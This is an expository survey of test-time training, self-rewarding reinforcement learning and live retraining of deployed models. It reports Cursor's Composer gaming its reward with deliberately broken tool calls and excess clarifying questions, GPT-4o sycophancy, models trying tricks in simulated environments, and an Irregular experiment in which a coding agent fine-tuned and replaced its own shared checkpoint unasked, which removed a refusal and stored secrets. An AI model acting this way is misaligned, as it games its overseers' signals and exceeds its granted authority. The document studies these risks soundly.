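The designs described so far require a model built around the new layer. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an ordinary pretrained transformer and uses some of its existing weights as fast weights, specifically W_down, the last matrix of the transformer's feed-forward networks. The model processes each chunk of text with the current matrix, then updates the matrix before the next chunk. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. W_down returns to its pretrained values at the end of each document.

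The inner loss is −⟨W_down z, v̂⟩, where z is the activation entering the matrix and v̂ is a target built from the embeddings (input vectors) of nearby tokens, including upcoming ones. Its gradient step is

W_down ← W_down + ηv̂zᵀ

summed over the chunk. This is plain addition again, so the method that fits most easily into existing models is also the one whose updates least resemble learning. The choice has a practical advantage: because the updates within a layer do not depend on one another, the hardware can compute them all in parallel and then add them up.

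Feng and colleagues changed the layer's training target from the current token to the next one. Suppose a document mentions "port 8080" and the word "port" comes up again later. A layer trained to reconstruct the current token learns to associate "port" with itself, whereas a layer trained on the next token learns to associate it with "8080", which the model needs for its prediction. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the next-token update raises the score of the correct word and the reconstruction update barely affects it. An inner loop can therefore reduce its own loss without helping the outer objective.

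The comparison understates a little what earlier designs can do. In deeper layers, the vector for one token already contains information about its neighbours, so an inner loss that appears to reconstruct a single token can link two different words. Still, a 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse on long texts when Feng and colleagues removed the part of the target that depends on later tokens.

To measure the overall gain, they further trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on the same data of about 35 billion tokens, one with the method and one without. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the method raised the average score from 74.3 to 78.7 at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000, but lowered it from 96.6 to 96.1 at 4,000. Two larger models gained between two and three points at 64,000 tokens. The effect was bigger in a four-billion-parameter transformer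 trained from scratch on texts of 8,000 tokens. Its score at 16,000 tokens rose from 6.6 to 20.0, which is still poor.

### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning*, which orders the parts of a model by how often they update, also applies this way of thinking to the optimiser that trains the model. With momentum, a training step is

m ← αm − η∇L, then W ← W + m

Behrouz and colleagues point out that the update to the momentum term m has the same form as the update to a linear-attention memory. Momentum is therefore also a memory, but of gradients instead of words. With the common decay of 0.9, about 99% of its content comes from the last 43 or so gradients. After long training on a new task, it retains almost nothing about which changes mattered for the previous task, so the optimiser may overwrite them.

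An optimiser with a second, slower momentum term reached a lower loss than two standard optimisers on image classification, but ran more slowly than one of them, Muon.

The continuum memory system applies the same idea to the model. It replaces the single feed-forward network in a transformer block with a chain of them, each updating at its own interval. One might update every 512 tokens and another every 2,000, with gradients accumulating between updates. When a fast network overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it. The inner loss can be next-token prediction, the model's usual loss, so the inner and outer objectives can take the same form, unlike in the key-value layers. In one variant, each faster network returns to its starting weights when its stretch of context ends.

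Hope is a full language-model architecture that places this chain after a modified Titans layer. Slow weights compute the keys, the values and the learning rate in Titans, but in Hope they are computed by small networks that themselves change during reading. Each network also generates the target for its own update, and the inner loss compares that target with the network's output. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) had already used the delta rule to revive a self-modifying layer from the 1990s. Hope's practical advance is that much of its training can run in parallel.

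Behrouz and colleagues trained several architectures with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. Hope also scored 100% on synthetic tasks such as parity, or deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A transformer reached at most 46% on parity. But the transformer was far better at exact recall, because attention keeps details that a fixed-size memory loses. When the models had to pick out the right entry from several similar ones in 16,000 tokens, the transformer succeeded 61.4% of the time, Hope 14.8% and Titans 8.2%.

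The results on continual learning are more distinctive. In one test, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, in sequence from material in their context, then translated phrases into English. Ordinary in-context learning did much worse with two languages in sequence than with one at a time. A model with three added levels of memory almost matched the results of in-context learning on each language separately. In another test, with facts scattered through very long texts, Hope stayed accurate at ten million tokens, while Titans declined quickly after one million. Both were fine-tuned for that test, and the performance of such small models can drop sharply without fine-tuning.

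Removing the continuum memory from Hope raised its average perplexity from 12.2 to 13.0, while keeping the network that generates values fixed during reading instead raised it to 13.9. Self-modification therefore seems to contribute at least as much as the different update speeds. Behrouz and colleagues still consider catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge as new knowledge arrives, an unsolved problem. They attribute it to compression, since a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room.

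### A discovery or a redescription?

*Nested Learning* claims that these layers work, and also makes a broader claim about deep learning architecture, which its subtitle calls an "illusion". It presents attention, feed-forward networks and optimisers all as memories that solve optimisation problems at different speeds.

Much of this only redescribes existing models. Linear attention can correctly be written as gradient steps, but so can any series of additions, as with Dherin and colleagues' result on prompts. The framework treats softmax attention as the exact solution of a small regression problem, because its output is the vector m that minimises Σsᵢ‖vᵢ − m‖², where the weights sᵢ measure how well each key matches the query. Every weighted average solves a problem of this form, including a teacher's weighted average of coursework and exam marks, so fitting the description doesn't show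 that a layer contains an optimiser.

Behrouz and colleagues also note that their levels describe the procedure. In classical multi-level optimisation, by contrast, the problems themselves form a hierarchy, and one problem's solution is used in the next. The similarity among the layers is not a new finding. Schlag and colleagues proved the central equivalence in 2021, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) writes Mamba2, Gated DeltaNet and several other layers as variants of one update rule without claiming that architecture is an illusion.

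The better argument for the framework is that it has led to designs that work. Hope outperformed the other fixed-memory models in its tests, and removing the parts inspired by nesting generally made it worse. These results show that nesting is a good guide for inventing layers, but not that transformers already contained hidden optimisers.

A useful test of whether "nested optimisation" literally describes a layer's code is whether the inner update depends on the remaining error. Delta-rule layers, test-time training layers and Titans pass this test, and MesaNet goes further by minimising its inner loss almost completely. Linear attention and In-Place Test-Time Training fail it because their updates only add new information, without correcting for the remaining error.

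### Delta-rule layers in service

Layers that pass this test are already in models whose weights anyone can download and run. According to Alibaba's published descriptions, Qwen3-Next (released in September 2025) and Qwen3.5 (February 2026) both use Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and standard attention in the fourth. Moonshot AI's October 2025 technical report on Kimi Linear describes the same three-to-one mix, with a finer forgetting gate that fades different parts of the memory at different rates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models in such detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models contain similar layers.

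Some deployed systems run one optimisation process inside another. When someone sends a prompt to Qwen3.5, most of its layers take a gradient step on an explicit loss for each token, and the network they belong to was itself shaped by training. These layers are not mesa-optimisers in the original 2019 sense, because their designers wrote the inner loop. Training shaped what that loop stores, but its objective is still accurate lookup.

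Although the fast weights change as the model reads, the checkpoint is still a fixed function from input to output, like an ordinary transformer. Apart from small numerical differences, the same text always produces the same fast weights. They start from zero for each sequence, and the server normally discards them afterwards, so one user's conversation doesn't affect the next user's model. A safety test of the checkpoint also tests the inner loop. Very long inputs are harder to cover, because the state after a million tokens depends on more text than most tests contain, but this is also true of a transformer with a long context.

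Fast weights make it harder to trace a model's output to the earlier text that influenced it. Attention keeps a separate entry for every token, so an investigator can see which earlier tokens a layer drew on and delete their entries. A delta-rule matrix blends all the tokens, and each update depends on the ones before it, so subtracting a single entry can't remove one sentence's influence.

Whether these updates matter beyond a single conversation depends mainly on whether the operator resets the matrix. The mathematics doesn't require a reset, so a server could save the matrix at the end of one session and load it at the start of the next. Mistaken or malicious associations would then carry over in a form that nobody can read, and the model would no longer start from the state its developer tested.

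## Updating an agent's weights in the middle of a task

Fast-weight layers train on whatever text passes through them. In an agent, much of that text is the agent's own work, so the system can train on the record of a task still in progress. Wang and colleagues' resetting adapter, published in July 2026 as Agentic Test-Time Training (aTTT), works this way.

aTTT is meant to stop agents from losing their way in long tasks. One example comes from ALFWorld, a set of 140 household tasks played out in text, with a limit of 50 steps each. The agent had to put two bars of soap in a bin. It found both on a countertop and picked up the first, but when it tried to pick up the second, the environment returned a message that nothing happened. The agent then kept putting down one bar and picking up the other until it ran out of steps, without ever going to the bin. In another run, with aTTT, the same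 model took the same first eight steps, then carried each bar to the bin in turn and finished at step 14.

### One round of training

After every five steps of the task, the system takes two gradient steps on the agent's latest message (its reasoning and next action), the latest observation, or a progress note that the model writes in a separate call. The agent then continues with the updated adapter, which accumulates changes until the task ends.

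When the system trains on a message or an observation, it uses only the most recent one, so it does not keep retraining on the start of the task. Separate processors do the training and load the new adapter into the running model in under a tenth of a second. With these updates, the 140 tasks took 28.3 minutes instead of 14.6, or 1.9 times as long. These are elapsed times, so they do not account for the additional processors.

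### A model that helps write its own training data

Training on a document doesn't change the document, but an agent's record of its task keeps growing, and the agent writes part of it. Training on a message makes the agent more likely to write similar ones, which the next update may then train on. Observations are also part of this loop because the agent's actions determine what it observes. For example, the agent gets the same reply each time it picks up the same bar of soap.

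While the agent is making progress, each update has something new to teach. Once it is stuck, the updates reinforce its repetition, which Wang and colleagues call the repeated self-training loop. They detect it by comparing the words in each new update text with the words in earlier ones. If W(x) is the set of words in a text x, its repetition is

ρ(x) = max |W(x) ∩ W(x′)| / |W(x) ∪ W(x′)|

where x′ ranges over the earlier update texts from the same task. For example, "take soapbar 1 from countertop" and "take soapbar 4 from countertop" contain six different words and share four of them, so ρ is 0.67. In failed tasks this number rose early and stayed high, while successful tasks kept producing newer text.

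A simple remedy is to skip an update when ρ is above 0.5. In the soap example, however, that would throw away the one new word, "4", along with the four old ones. aTTT keeps the update and reduces the loss on its repeated parts. Each token gets the weight

w = max(w_min, 1/(1 + f))

To find f, the system looks at every three-token sequence in the new text that includes the token, counts how often each one occurs in earlier updates, and takes the highest count. The minimum weight, w_min, is 0.05.

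Suppose earlier updates contain "put soapbar 4 on countertop" three times, and the new text is "put soapbar 4 in garbagecan". Counting each word as one token, the weights are:

| Token | f | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| put | 3 | 0.25 |
| soapbar | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| in | 0 | 1 |
| garbagecan | 0 | 1 |

The new destination therefore counts four times as much as the familiar opening. This weighting weakens the loop but does not reverse it. A phrase that appears once in each of ten updates gets weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, which add up to about 2.9 instead of 10, but each update still makes the phrase more probable.

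### What the updates achieved

Without any updates, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, completed 50.7% of the ALFWorld tasks. Adapting it once before each task raised this to 52.4%. Updates during the task had the following effects, averaged over three runs:

| Text used for training | Success, all tokens weighted equally | Success with aTTT |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | 53.1% | 55.7% |
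| Latest observation | 51.0% | 55.5% |
| Progress note | 52.1% | 54.3% |

The unweighted updates barely helped, and on another model, Gemma-3-12B, they sometimes slightly lowered the success rate. That model succeeded 22.4% of the time without updates and 21.7% when it trained on observations with every token weighted equally. Most of these averages have a standard error of one to two points, so some of the differences could be chance. But aTTT did better than unweighted updates in all nine combinations of model and training text, which is unlikely to be chance.

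Updating more often did not help. With an update after every step, the success rate was 51.0%, hardly better than with no updates, because the texts changed less between updates. In a control experiment, skipping repetitive updates worked better than skipping the same number at random, which supports the focus on repetition.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the adapter moved the model from its original behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. In failed tasks, the divergence rose above 2.0 with unweighted updates but stayed below 0.5 with aTTT. An agent can therefore drift far from the model its developer tested during a single 50-step task, and the drift is largest when the training isn't helping.

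The soap example is not good evidence for the weighting, though. The two runs first differed at step 9, when the adapter had received only one update, after step 5. That update had no earlier text to repeat, so all its tokens had full weight. The difference came from either this ordinary update or chance.

On SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix real bugs in software projects, aTTT raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 35.6% to 38.4% and that of the 27-billion-parameter version from 57.8% to 62.7%. These experiments compared aTTT only with leaving the weights unchanged, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the weighting.

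The researchers think aTTT mainly preserves abilities the model already has and teaches it little. This is plausible, because all the training text comes from the task itself and contains no worked solutions. The larger Qwen model's results also fit this explanation. It gained little on ALFWorld, where it seldom got stuck, and 4.9 points on the longer software tasks, where its update texts were about six times as repetitive. The results for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, fit less well. It had little ability on ALFWorld to preserve, yet its success rate there rose from 1.9% to as much as 4.8% with aTTT. A direct test would be to let the unmodified agent retry the tasks it solved only with aTTT. Solving most of them on some attempt would suggest that it already had the ability.

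The best training text also differed from model to model, and aTTT has no way to choose it. A system could learn to choose it, and another trained process would then control which data the system trains on.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Reinforcement learning, unlike next-word prediction, can take account of how well the agent did, but a model in use rarely has an answer key to score against. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the model's own answers to produce the score. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches that one and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a training method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The method goes through a whole set of questions many times,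 so what the model learns from one question can affect its answers to the others.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Some of the models also finished well above their initial majority-vote scores, so they had done more than copy their original votes. Part of the improvement may have come from finishing answers sooner, since an answer that hits the length limit usually scores nothing. On the easiest problems in another test, where the limit was 3,072 tokens, a smaller model's average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%.

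Zuo and colleagues point out that many of the rewards can be right even when the majority is wrong, which may help explain why the method still works. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten samples contain 12 twice, 7 three times and five other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 7, but the five scattered answers still get 0, as they should. On the AIME questions, the vote was right only 37% of the time at first, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. But a high share of correct rewards doesn't guarantee that training helps. In the example, only the three 7s earn a reward, so training makes 7 more probable at the expense of the correct answer.

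He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. If the majority answer has probability p, each round of training pushes it towards

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. Take a value of β that makes e^(1/β) equal to 2, and suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct one 30% of the time and various others the remaining 30%. If each round went all the way to this target, the odds of the wrong answer would double every time. After three rounds it would have a probability of 84%, and the correct answer would be down to 8%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, its probability approaches 1.

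This calculation treats each question separately, but what a model learns from one question can help with another, even when it learns the wrong answer. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, rewarding its confidence rather than agreement among its answers. The most confident answers to all six were mostly wrong, but after this training the model solved two other problems it had previously got wrong. Such gains did not last when they trained a model with majority voting on about 17,000 problems. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell, and even with the most stable settings accuracy fell after about 1,000 training steps. Training on small sets of questions did not cause this collapse, so they still recommend the method for adapting a model to a narrow task.

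Average scores can hide declines on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem separately while training three small models. The models became more consistent on 44.5% of the problems, which they could already solve. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they previously could not, and got worse at 21.6%. The declines were greatest in weaker models. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at more than half the problems in one set, even though its average score on that set rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Once a wrong answer became dominant on a problem, the correct one seldom recovered.

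*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority vote: an unlucky sample, and a model whose most common answer is wrong. Taking more samples helps only with the first. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the answers before the vote, which adds evidence from outside the model.

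### Amplifying safe and harmful behaviour

A vote can reinforce any common behaviour, including how a model responds to requests it ought to refuse. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training on mathematics questions alone left the models' safety largely unchanged. When the researchers mixed in harmful requests, models that already tended to refuse usually refused more often after training. One model that had complied with most of the requests in one set complied with even more.

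Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Their results suggest, more precisely, that it amplifies the most common label, which depends on how the software extracts labels from the text. The smallest model at first complied with about three quarters of one set of harmful requests, and after training it refused them all. The researchers attribute the much larger gain in refusals than in compliance to the voting procedure, which compared only the ends of the responses. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers all end differently, so refusals can win the vote even when they are a minority.

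When the added material was ordinary, harmless instructions, all five models complied with harmful ones more often, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Rewarding a model for following instructions apparently made it more compliant in general. An operator could cause this without any attacker.

The mixed training also weakened the models' reasoning. All five ended up worse at mathematics than after training on mathematics alone, and some ended up below their starting point. Several repeated stock phrases whatever the question was. A simple filter that gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number prevented the problem in one case, but deliberately designed inputs got past it. These models are small, and a larger one with a better reward might degrade less. The experiments still show that a system can do well on a safety test and then become less safe by learning from its users' harmless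 questions.

### Context, weights or both

Wang and colleagues also tried simply putting their progress notes in the agent's context. This gave a success rate of 49.3%, slightly below the rate without notes, while training on the same notes gave 54.3%. But the notes only summarised a record that was already in the agent's context, so they made the prompt longer and added little information.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) reports a broader comparison, which used Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: bugs in one code repository, file-handling jobs in a set of simulated apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one financial database. Tasks within an environment had a lot in common, so experience with one could help with the next.

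The agent made sixteen attempts at each new task, which the researchers scored before it learned from them. It then adapted, made at least one more round of attempts for practice, adapted again, and moved on to the next task. Unlike in aTTT, the agent kept its weight changes from one task to the next. The researchers repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

The agent adapted in context by keeping full records of earlier attempts and their results in a space of about 76,000 tokens. It adapted its weights by training an adapter with one of two methods, GRPO or SDPO. GRPO made attempts with above-average rewards more probable. Here the rewards came from each environment's own checks, such as whether the repository's tests passed, so a mistake could not earn a reward just by being common. SDPO showed a copy of the model a successful attempt or some feedback, then trained the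 agent, which did not see that help, to match the copy's predictions.

The table gives success rates in per cent. When the agent used context, it kept one successful attempt per task until it ran out of space.

| Adaptation | Repository | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
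| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone worked much better than GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to context raised the mean score by only 2.2 points, and it lowered the score on the app tasks. GRPO helped much more, adding 6.3 points, when the agent also kept its failed attempts in context. But an operator could get nearly the same benefit without training by removing the failed attempts, which added 5.9 points.

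Weight updates were most useful where past experience encouraged the agent to take shortcuts. With earlier attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking up how its environment worked. This saved time, but the agent also stopped checking its answers, and on the database tasks it increasingly submitted queries without running them first. After GRPO training, it tested its queries again and still spent little time relearning the environments. The database was also the only environment where GRPO alone did about as well as context alone.

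In one of the app tasks, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between its user and three roommates. In one attempt, the agent with context alone asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted its work. With GRPO added, it divided 119 by 4, asked for $29.75 each, and read the requests back before submitting. All sixteen attempts with GRPO succeeded, compared with ten without it.

Extra checking does not fully explain the gains. On the last database task of the same run, every attempt with context and GRPO tested a query first, but only two of the sixteen succeeded. With context and SDPO, six attempts succeeded, although none tested anything. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the checks caused the gains.

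The comparison is also a limited guide to practice. GRPO used more computation than the context method, because it needed eight training steps per task on top of the attempts that both methods made. The sequences had only 21 to 44 tasks. Over hundreds of tasks, the context would have to leave out most of the agent's experience, which should favour updating the weights. However, few users would let an agent try every job sixteen times, and few real jobs come with an automatic check that gives a reliable reward.

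The researchers also took agents that had adapted using both a memory and an adapter, removed one or the other, and tested them on tasks they had already practised. The complete agent always did best. On the app tasks, the adapter without the memory did worse than the original model, probably because training had fitted it to an agent that could consult its old records. An operator who clears such an agent's memory, perhaps for privacy, would be running an untested combination that may perform worse than the original model.

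## Retraining the served model, by its operator or by the agent

An aTTT adapter resets after each task, so a bad update affects only that task. When training changes the shared checkpoint, a bad update affects every user until somebody replaces the checkpoint. Usually the operator does this training on purpose, but in an experiment published in September 2026, a coding agent retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

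### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's completion feature, Cursor Tab, runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to accept a suggestion or can ignore it. Sometimes the code written so far doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, and then the model should show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting.

A separate filter can decide when to withhold a suggestion. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Cursor's rival GitHub Copilot had one with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the filter's score was below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor instead trained the completion model itself to hold back. Cursor's method can draw on what the model has learned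 about code, but a filter with 11 inputs is much easier to inspect.

In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model then suggests edits elsewhere in the code.

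Cursor trains the model on this reward by policy gradient. If J is the average reward, s the state of the user's code, a the model's action, and π_θ(a | s) the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action, then

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

Each step makes rewarded actions more probable and penalised ones less so. The average E has to be taken over actions that the current model chooses. If an update leads the model to offer three lines of code where it used to offer one, Cursor knows how programmers reacted to the single line, but not how they would react to the three. It has to put the new model in front of users to find out.

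Deployment is therefore a step in training. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so each cycle of one and a half to two hours can draw on about 25 to 33 million of them.

The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they did not want. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept 30 out of 79, and the number of unwanted ones would fall from 70 to 49.

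### A new version of the agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, first learns in simulated coding environments. Training on real use avoids two problems with simulation. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but a simulated user is much harder to build. The model can also sometimes work out whether its environment is real, and it tries tricks in a fake one to get a better reward, Federico Cassano of Cursor said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

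*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its model on user interactions. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, calculates a change to all of the model's weights, and tests the new version. If it has not become significantly worse, Cursor deploys it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that one of the tests, CursorBench, imitates the terse instructions programmers give to agents.

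The feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of it. As with Cursor Tab, speed matters because the longer the company trains on reactions to an old version, the more likely it is to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. But a five-hour cycle leaves little time for testing. A week-long safety evaluation would be about 33 checkpoints out of date when it finished.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. With real-time training, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains for a product already in wide use, and repeated cycles could add to them. But the first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence that the code itself improved. For example,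 a faulty edit may remain in a codebase because nobody has noticed the bug.

Cursor presented its approach as unusual in 2025, when most other developers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. Other companies can now copy the basic loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives instructions for a code-completion system that learns from each acceptance or rejection, with an A/B test before deployment.

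Cursor also plans to learn from longer tasks, where users might check in only every few hours. Feedback on a finished job would be rarer but clearer than a reaction to a single edit. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Separate versions would limit how far a bad update could spread, but Cursor would have many more models to test.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

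Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer exploited its reward. The agent must issue a correctly formatted tool call to read a file or run a command. In one case, Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Policy gradient training can produce this behaviour even when broken calls earn no reward. Suppose that on a difficult task the model issues a valid call 90% of the time, but usually fails the task anyway, and issues a broken call the other 10%. Training penalises the failures but ignores the broken calls, so valid calls become less probable. Because the two probabilities must add up to one, broken calls become more probable by the same amount. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

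The second case was harder to spot because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not be penalised for code it did not write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good assistant asks when an instruction is ambiguous, but nothing in this reward would eventually have made asking another question a worse choice than editing. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and rewrote the reward.

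Both exploits work because the model isn't penalized for not attempting the work. Cursor Tab's designers deliberately gave inaction a score of zero because they wanted fewer suggestions, but the same score creates a loophole when the model is supposed to finish a task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk with live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. They describe each attempted exploit as, in effect, a bug report. The argument is convincing for behaviour that annoys people or changes a metric the company monitors, but it doesn't hold for behaviour that users like when they shouldn't.

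OpenAI had a problem with a misleading training signal in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, listed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the changes. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in offline tests, and users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI was updating its model far less often than Cursor does, so updating less often does not fix a misleading signal.

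### An agent that retrained its own model

In Cursor's loop, people decide to train the model and choose the reward. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (16 September 2026) examines what happens when an agent can make those decisions. Irregular is an Israeli start-up that tests AI systems, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use its services, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026).

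The experiment imitated a company that runs an open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines and uses it for more than one job. One copy of the model powered a coding agent. Another copy, loaded from the same checkpoint, powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated ordinary English into kelp, a query language that the researchers had invented. Given a request to subtract 1.09 from every rating in a table and store the results in a new column, for example, it should produce

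kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)

Because kelp existed only in the experiment, the model could not have learned it in its original training. The application initially got 0% of the test queries right, so any later success had to come from something the agent did.

The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly, without mentioning training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for testing it, training software, the model's weights, and a way to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it, and replaced the checkpoint. The application and every later instance of the coding agent then ran on the new model.

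The agent could instead, for instance, have added a description of kelp and a few examples to the application's prompt. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison, adaptation through context worked better on average than training alone. Irregular found that agents were less likely to propose fine-tuning when a clear fix was available within the application, and more likely to propose it when they had training tools and weights. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training.

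The agents were less reliable at completing the update, which is unsurprising because an agent has to assemble suitable examples, train on them, check the result and switch the running system to the new checkpoint. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each step, it would complete all four only 41% of the time.

Other evidence suggests that teaching a model kelp is the kind of training that agents do well. PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can turn a raw language model into a useful assistant by itself, given internet access and a fixed budget of computing power. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, the best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the versions tuned by the original developers. On a narrow task with a clear measure of success, however, an agent could outperform the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained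 a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, to 89% on function calling (issuing correctly formatted requests to software), while the official version scored 67%. Translation into an invented query language is similarly narrow and easy to score. The leading models of late 2026 are also considerably more capable than that agent, so they are unlikely to have much difficulty completing such an update.

### How far the result generalises

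The researchers supplied everything the agent needed, including the weights, the training software and the route into production. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary request can lead to self-modification under favourable conditions, but not how often this happens in real companies. Most coding agents run on vendor-hosted models and cannot reach the weights. The risk applies mainly to organisations that host their own models and give agents broad access to the machines.

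The result is also not good evidence that the agent wanted to change itself. A human engineer with the same tools might well fine-tune a model that knows nothing about kelp too. The agent ran on the model it proposed to fine-tune because the company used a single checkpoint for the agent and the application. Researchers could test whether that mattered to the agent by comparing this arrangement with one in which the two run on different models. If agents propose fine-tuning equally often in both, self-modification is a side effect of sharing a checkpoint.

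The term "self-modification" is also slightly misleading, because the agent changed the checkpoint that its successors would load. If a later agent retrains the model, a model that an earlier agent altered will be choosing the training data. This resembles the feedback in aTTT, where an agent trains on text that it helped to write, except that the weights don't reset at the end of the task.

A single round of such training is far from recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes a system better at producing the next. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, Wen (2026) points out that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive self-improvement. Wen concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but no study has demonstrated reliably accelerating improvement. Learning about kelp does not make a model better at training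 models, and narrow fine-tuning could even make it worse at programming.

The experiment is more informative about instructions. People usually tell an agent what outcome they want and leave the method open, which is much of the reason for using one. A careful engineer would probably ask before altering a model that other teams depend on. The request to fix the application didn't require the agent to ask first, and the agent had the access to alter the model.

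### Permission to train and permission to deploy

Irregular demonstrated two side effects of letting an agent retrain a shared model. Training could store confidential information in the weights, and the new model could repeat it even without access to the original. In another demonstration, training removed a refusal the model had learned. Each change affected every service and coding agent that used the checkpoint.

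The first effect undermines ordinary access control. A company can restrict who opens a confidential file and delete it when it is no longer needed. Neither measure helps once the file's contents are in the weights of a model that the whole company can query. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would remove the contents, but only if someone has kept one and realises it is needed.

An agent's own tests could easily miss both effects. An agent that has to fix kelp queries will naturally test those, and a model can score perfectly on them while revealing a password or answering a request it used to refuse. The change is also hard to review directly, because the difference between two checkpoints is a very long list of numbers, not source code that programmers can check line by line.

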